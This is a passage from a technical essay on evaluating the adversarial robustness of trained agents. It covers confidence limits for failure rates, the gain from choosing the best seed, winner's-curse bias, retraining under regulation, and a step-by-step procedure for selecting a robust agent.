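| Agents tested, all of which pass | Upper limit on the share that would fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One certified agent is therefore compatible with a training recipe that fails 19 times out of 20. Keeping the upper confidence limit on the failure rate below 5% takes 59 agents if none fail and 93 if one does.

The formula also works for scores and doesn't need a pass mark. With 95% confidence, at most a share q of further agents would score below the worst of the n already tested. For the ten MNIST networks, q is 26%, so up to 26% of new networks from the recipe could have fewer proofs than the worst of the ten.

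These limits hold only if the agents are a random sample of what the recipe produces. The best five of 250 agents are not a random sample. Ten agents fine-tuned from one pretrained network aren't either if the claim also covers pretraining, because the sample size for that stage is one. The developer must also choose the test before seeing the results, and a weak attack will make the limits too low.

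When a proof takes seconds, as it did for the robots' collision tests, verifying each new agent takes less work and provides more information than estimating q. Estimating q by sampling is more useful when verification is impractical, as it is for large networks, or when someone has to judge a training recipe before the final agent exists.

### Approving a model that will be retrained

Regulators have to make that kind of judgement when a manufacturer plans to retrain a product after approval. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system has a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning in use, it exempts changes that the provider planned in advance and documented for the original assessment. US law similarly lets a medical device manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, such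 as retraining on new data, and how the manufacturer will test them. If the Food and Drug Administration authorises the plan, changes that follow it need no new application.

How well this works for robustness depends on the tests in the plan. If the plan checked only accuracy, with a threshold of 99.4%, all ten MNIST networks would pass, including two whose certified robustness differs by 83 points. Requiring a new proof for every retrained model, or a new attack where no proof is feasible, would reveal the difference.

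## What does picking the best-scoring agent select for?

Developers who retrain a product can train several agents from different seeds and ship only the best one, usually judged by clean score. How much this protects against an attacker depends on how strongly clean score correlates with success under attack among agents trained with the same recipe.

Suppose that both vary between seeds according to a normal distribution. Let σ be the between-seed spread of attacked success, and let ρ be its correlation with clean score. An agent whose clean score is one standard deviation above the mean then has an attacked success that is, on average, ρσ above the mean. The best of K agents by clean score is on average m(K) standard deviations above the mean, where m(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. Compared with picking an agent at random, the expected gain in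 attacked success is therefore

gain = ρ · σ · m(K)

For ten agents, m(10) is about 1.54. If σ is 25 points, roughly as in the earlier invented example, picking the agent with the best clean score gains about 4 points when ρ is 0.1 and loses about 4 points when ρ is −0.1.

Training more agents helps little. With 1,000 agents, m(K) is only 3.24, which raises the gain from 4 points to 8. The developer is also almost as likely to end up with a fragile agent as someone who picks at random, because with ρ at 0.1 the chosen agent's success under attack still has a standard deviation of 24.9 points.

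Clean scores do help when some runs fail to learn the task. *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (2025) gives the number of runs needed to keep the chance that every run fails below δ. If each run fails with probability γ, that number is log δ / log γ, rounded up. With a failure rate of 25%, four runs bring the chance below 1%. But selecting by clean score can only weed out failures that show up in that score.

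### How closely do clean and attacked scores go together?

ρ is hard to estimate among agents that all score near 100%, because their measured differences are mostly luck. Suppose that true clean success rates average 95% with a standard deviation of 1 point. A test of 100 episodes adds random error with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If true clean success has a correlation of 0.5 with attacked success, measured clean success has a correlation of only about 0.21. The error also makes selection less effective, because the developer has to choose by measured scores. The expected gain in attacked success from picking the best of ten agents falls from 19 points to 8. With 2,000 episodes per agent, it would be 17.

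The correlation also depends on which agents a researcher includes. If it is 0.5 among all agents from a recipe, it falls to about 0.11 in a group whose clean scores vary only a fifth as much. It is undefined when every agent has the maximum clean score. The three curriculum agents that Wu and Vorobeychik trained for Pong all had a clean score of 21.0, so a researcher couldn't use that score to tell the agent that lost every game under attack from the one that won every game.

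A weak correlation is also hard to detect in a small sample. With ten agents, a measured correlation of 0.1 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.57 to 0.69. A researcher would need about 780 agents for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.1 from zero.

D'Amour and colleagues measured such correlations for models with nearly equal ordinary scores:

| Models | Number | Second measure | Correlation with ordinary score | 95% interval |
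|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic predictors of eye pressure | 1,000 | Accuracy in a different population | 0.14 | 0.07 to 0.20 |
| ResNet-50 image classifiers | 50 | Accuracy on ObjectNet | 0.22 | −0.06 to 0.47 |
| Larger, pretrained image classifiers | 30 | Accuracy on ObjectNet | 0.47 | 0.13 to 0.71 |
| BERT, sentence similarity | 100 | Reliance on gender stereotypes | 0.21 | 0.00 to 0.40 |
| BERT, pronoun resolution | 100 | Reliance on gender stereotypes | 0.08 | −0.13 to 0.28 |

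For the two BERT tasks, a positive correlation is undesirable because it means the more accurate models relied slightly more on stereotypes. The genetic predictors differ in which gene variants they use, not in their seed. With these values, the formula gives a gain of about 0.07 points on ObjectNet from picking the best of ten ResNet-50 models by ordinary accuracy.

A recent example from image classification shows how fragile such estimates are. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) lists results for eight seeds of a training method meant to help with damaged photos. Accuracy ranges from 68.2% to 68.5% on ordinary photos and from 34.2% to 37.6% on damaged ones. The correlation between the two works out at 0.20, but it becomes −0.44 without the seed that did best on damaged photos. Three seeds tie for the highest accuracy on ordinary photos, and they include both the worst and the best of the eight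 on damaged photos.

None of these values comes from reinforcement-learning agents tested under attack. Wu and Vorobeychik tested three such agents on RoadRunner, and the one with the lowest clean score resisted the strongest attack best, but three agents are too few for a meaningful correlation. A small positive ρ is a reasonable guess based on the other fields, though even its sign is uncertain for attacked agents.

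### Choosing by attacked success

A developer who attacks every agent can pick the one that scores best under attack. The same formula applies, but ρ is now the correlation between measured and true success under attack. Suppose an agent's score varies with a standard deviation of 10 points when the attack is rerun, and sampling 100 episodes adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation is then 25/√(25² + 10² + 5²), or 0.91.

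| Agents trained | Gain from clean score, ρ = −0.1 | Gain from clean score, ρ = 0.1 | Gain from clean score, ρ = 0.5 | Gain from attacked success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 points | 2 points | 11 points | 19 points |
| 5 | −3 points | 3 points | 15 points | 27 points |
| 10 | −4 points | 4 points | 19 points | 35 points |

When the correlation ρ between clean score and robustness is 0.5, attacking three agents and keeping the most robust one improves robustness about as much as choosing from ten by clean score. When ρ is 0.1, it improves robustness five times as much. For the same budget, attacking agents will therefore usually improve robustness more than training extra seeds.

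The last column assumes that the developer's attack is as good as the one the agent will face in use. Agents' rankings can reverse between attacks, so robustness to a weak attack is only a proxy for robustness to a strong one, and the correlation between the two is unknown.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Each agent's test score is an unbiased estimate of how well that agent does. The highest of several scores is not, because the agent that comes out on top is likely to have had good luck in the test. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, describe the same bias in medical trials and in machine learning. In the normal model its size is

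inflation = m(K) · τ² / √(σ² + τ²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. In the example with ten agents, τ² is 10² + 5² = 125, so the inflation is about 7 points. If the average agent succeeds 50% of the time under attack, the winner will score about 92% in the test and really succeed about 85% of the time.

The winner's score is most inflated when the agents hardly differ. If σ were 5 points instead of 25, the winner would appear 19 points better than average but would really be only 3 points better. Clean scores are inflated too. The best of ten agents that all have a true success rate of 95% will score about 98% in tests of 100 episodes.

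Tests on real robots are often much smaller. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* used ten attempts per test, and two tests of the same trained policy differed by 2 successes on average. Chance alone would produce an average difference of 1.8 for a policy that succeeds half the time. If five policies all succeeded half the time, the best-scoring one would still get about 7 out of 10.

The inflation can be smaller than simple theory predicts. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured it for programs that search automatically for a good prediction model. Choosing by test score instead of a separate validation score inflated the result by an average of 0.11 percentage points with 2 candidates, 0.13 with 10 and 0.27 with 80, across 58 datasets. The candidates were all scored on the same test examples, and an example that is hard for every candidate doesn't affect which one wins. Developers can get the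 same benefit by running every agent on the same episodes, so that τ includes only the luck that differs between agents. Luck in the attack is harder to equalize, because the search runs separately against each agent.

Testing the winner on fresh episodes removes the inflation due to lucky episodes, and rerunning the attack removes the inflation due to a lucky search. Neither helps if the attack consistently misses certain weaknesses. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves that the bias can remain even with separate data if the model used to judge the options is wrong. In its example, a straight-line model recommends the most extreme treatment, where there are few data, and predicts a benefit when the actual benefit is zero.

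Picking the best-scoring agent can also favor agents with weaknesses that the developer's attack misses. Suppose 5% of agents have a serious weakness that this attack never finds. A group of ten agents then has a 40% chance of including at least one of them. That agent would look very robust, so it would probably be picked, and it would do just as well on new episodes under the same attack. The final test therefore needs at least one attack of a different kind.

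### Choosing robot policies by adding noise

*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, a robot-arm study, provides a practical example of selection by robustness. The researchers kept the seed that succeeded most often under random noise. To control the real arm, they collected 80,000 simulated attempts from a trained policy and used them to train a second policy that works from camera images.

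The researchers found a link between success under noise and real-world performance, but they don't report its coefficient or the number of seeds, so the formula can't be used to calculate a gain from it. The link is still plausible. A real arm differs from a simulated one in many small ways, such as friction and a slow gripper, and all of these will hurt a technique that needs perfect timing, such as dropping the peg and catching it. Risky techniques like this could also make ρ negative if they score slightly higher in simulation.

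Success without added noise was a poor guide from one task to another:

| Task | Camera policy in simulation | Camera policy on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 55% | 85% |
| Screwing in a table leg | 44% | 56% |
| Fitting a drawer | 84% | 15% |

The task with the best simulated result had by far the worst real one. The results are for three tasks rather than three seeds, and the real trials counted an attempt as a failure only if a person had to step in, so the columns aren't strictly comparable.

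An agent that resists noise may still be vulnerable to an attacker. The noise in this study changed the robot's movements but not its observations, so a policy could pass the test and still be easy to fool with a false observation. Even a test that adds noise to the observations can fail to distinguish a robust agent from a fragile one.

Two invented agents each have 100 sensors that all report the same sign, s. Each agent multiplies the readings by its weights, adds up the results and acts on the sign of the total. The first agent has a weight of 10 on one sensor and ignores the others. The second has a weight of 1 on 55 sensors and −1 on the other 45. Both get a total of 10 × s, so both are always right on true readings.

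| Test | First agent is right | Second agent is right |
|---|---|---|
| True readings | 100% | 100% |
| Independent random noise on every sensor, standard deviation 0.5 | 98% | 98% |
| Attacker changes every sensor by up to 0.2 | 100% | 0% |

Noise affects both agents equally because its effect depends on the sum of the squared weights, which is 100 for each. The attack's effect depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 10 for the first agent and 100 for the second. The attacker can therefore shift the first agent's total by 2 and the second's by 20, although each change is smaller than the typical noise. Choosing between these agents by their success under noise is no better than choosing at random.

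### Is it legitimate to choose a seed?

Le and Cao found large differences in certified robustness between seeds, but they argue against using the seed with the most proofs. That choice seems obvious, since the proofs concern that particular network, but they call it "post-validation hyperparameter tuning", meaning that the developer treats the seed as a setting and adjusts it after seeing the results. They also argue that if changing an arbitrary number improves robustness this much, we have little reason to think the network has learned the real structure of the problem. Their third objection is that the advantage may not carry over to new images.

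Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, takes almost the opposite position on language-processing models. He treats the seed as a setting like the learning rate and recommends trying several and keeping the best. He considers this safe if the choice is based on validation data. He considers it risky to fix a single seed, which understates what an architecture can do, or to compare two methods by varying only the seed. Of the 85 papers he reviewed, 48 used seeds in one of these risky ways, and 12 used them to choose a model.

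The two sides are partly talking about different data. Bethard has developers choose a model on one set of data and report results on another, while Le and Cao object to choosing on the same data used for the reported result. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a test set stops giving unbiased results once someone has used it to choose, so it doesn't matter what the developer calls the data.

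We can apply the inflation formula to Le and Cao's networks. On the handwritten digits at ε = 0.007, we would expect the best of ten networks to have about 44 points more certified robustness than the average, with at most about 1 of those points due to luck in the choice of test images. On the Mars pictures at ε = 0.0006, the expected lead is 9 points, and luck could account for 6 of them. Choosing the best-scoring seed would therefore have improved robustness a lot on the digits but might have improved it only a little on the Mars pictures. In both cases the proofs remain valid for the images they cover, but the estimate for other images is too high.

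The objection about structure applies more to researchers than to developers. A developer ships one agent and needs it to withstand attacks, no matter why it does. But if σ is 25, a researcher who compares the best of ten agents from a new method with a single agent from an old one gives the new method an advantage of about 38 points, even if the methods are equally good.

A good agent also doesn't show that its training settings are good. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) tuned settings on one, three or five seeds, then tested the best ones on five new seeds. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, the best settings from one tuning method performed more than four times worse on the new seeds. Copying a chosen agent's weights preserves its performance, but a developer can't expect another training run with the same settings to match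 it.

A developer can reasonably choose a seed if they then check the chosen agent independently and make claims only about that agent. To make claims about future agents too, the developer should repeat the whole procedure several times, including the choice, and report how the chosen agents vary.

### A selection procedure

A developer who can afford several training runs could proceed as follows:

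1. Before training, decide on the minimum clean success, the attacks and budgets that matter, and the attacked success that the final agent must reach.
2. Train the agents from scratch with different seeds, and keep a record of every run, including failures.
3. Discard agents below the minimum clean success, and ignore clean scores from then on.
4. Run several kinds of quick attack on each remaining agent, using the same episodes and an equally thorough search for all. Include attacks computed on the other agents.
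5. Run the full search for attacks on the best two or three agents, and choose the one whose lowest result is highest.
6. Test that agent on new episodes with new attack runs, including at least one kind of attack that played no part in the choice. Report this result as the agent's attacked success.

If the chosen agent fails the final check, the developer should use a new check for the runner-up, because reusing the same one would turn it into another round of selection.

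Training time varies widely. In the dexterity study, a peg-insertion policy took eight hours on four graphics processors and about eight more hours of fine-tuning on one, or about 40 processor-hours. Ten seeds would take about 400. The table-leg policy took 160 processor-hours per seed. Searching for attacks can take more computing time than training. Andam and colleagues needed roughly 1,400 processor-hours per agent, and at that rate, running the full search on three agents instead of ten would save about 9,800 processor-hours.

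How many agents to train depends on the aim. For the highest success under attack, returns diminish quickly, since m(K) is 0.85 for 3 agents, 1.54 for 10 and 2.04 for 30. If the agent only has to pass a fixed test, the rule for failed runs gives the number. Amir and colleagues proved that 63 of their 260 PPO-trained robots would always avoid an obstacle straight ahead. If each new seed has the same 24% chance of passing, a developer needs 11 agents for a 95% chance that at least one passes.

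The final check is practical in simulation, where 400 episodes bring the standard error down to 2.5 points or less. On a real robot it may be too expensive. Zrnic and Fithian offer a partial substitute, a statistical correction that gives a valid confidence interval for the winner from the same data used to choose it. The correction works even if the candidates' results are related, as they are when all agents face the same episodes, but it can't account for a weakness that no attack found.

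### When only one training run is affordable

A developer with one agent has nothing to choose from, so the winner's curse doesn't arise. The agent still needs the thorough attack and the independent check. If it fails, the developer can train it further against attacks, restrict its use or not release it. Bethard accepts a single seed when resources are extremely limited, as long as the researcher warns that the result may understate what the architecture can do. For vulnerability, the researcher should warn that the agent may be either more or less robust than most agents from its recipe.

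Even one run produces many policies, because the weights change during training, and the last policy is often not the best. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of choosing a policy from a run, using PPO agents trained on seven simulated control tasks with 30 seeds each. The first keeps the last policy, and the second keeps the policy with the best recent training episodes. The third regularly tests the current policy on five separate episodes and keeps the best, which adds about 20% to the computation needed for training.

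Echevarrieta and colleagues judged the choices by measuring each policy's return from 500 starting positions not used to make them. Choosing by separate tests gave the better policy in about 66% of comparisons with the other two methods, and some of the rest were ties. When the last policy had fallen far below the best one in its run, choosing by separate tests did better than keeping the last policy every time.

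These results concern clean return, but a developer could test vulnerability to attacks the same way, by saving ten versions of the agent late in training and attacking each one. Amir and colleagues found that further training sometimes destroyed a safety property they had already proved, so versions from one run can differ in safety.

The versions are more alike than agents trained from different seeds, which reduces the gain. If their attacked success rates have a correlation of r with one another, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r at 0.8 and σ at 25 points, the best of ten versions would still be about 17 points better than the average version, before allowing for measurement noise. That is about four times the gain from training ten separate agents and choosing by clean score with ρ at 0.1. The 0.8 is an assumption, and if the versions turn out to be almost equally vulnerable,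 the developer will have learned that choosing among them can't help.
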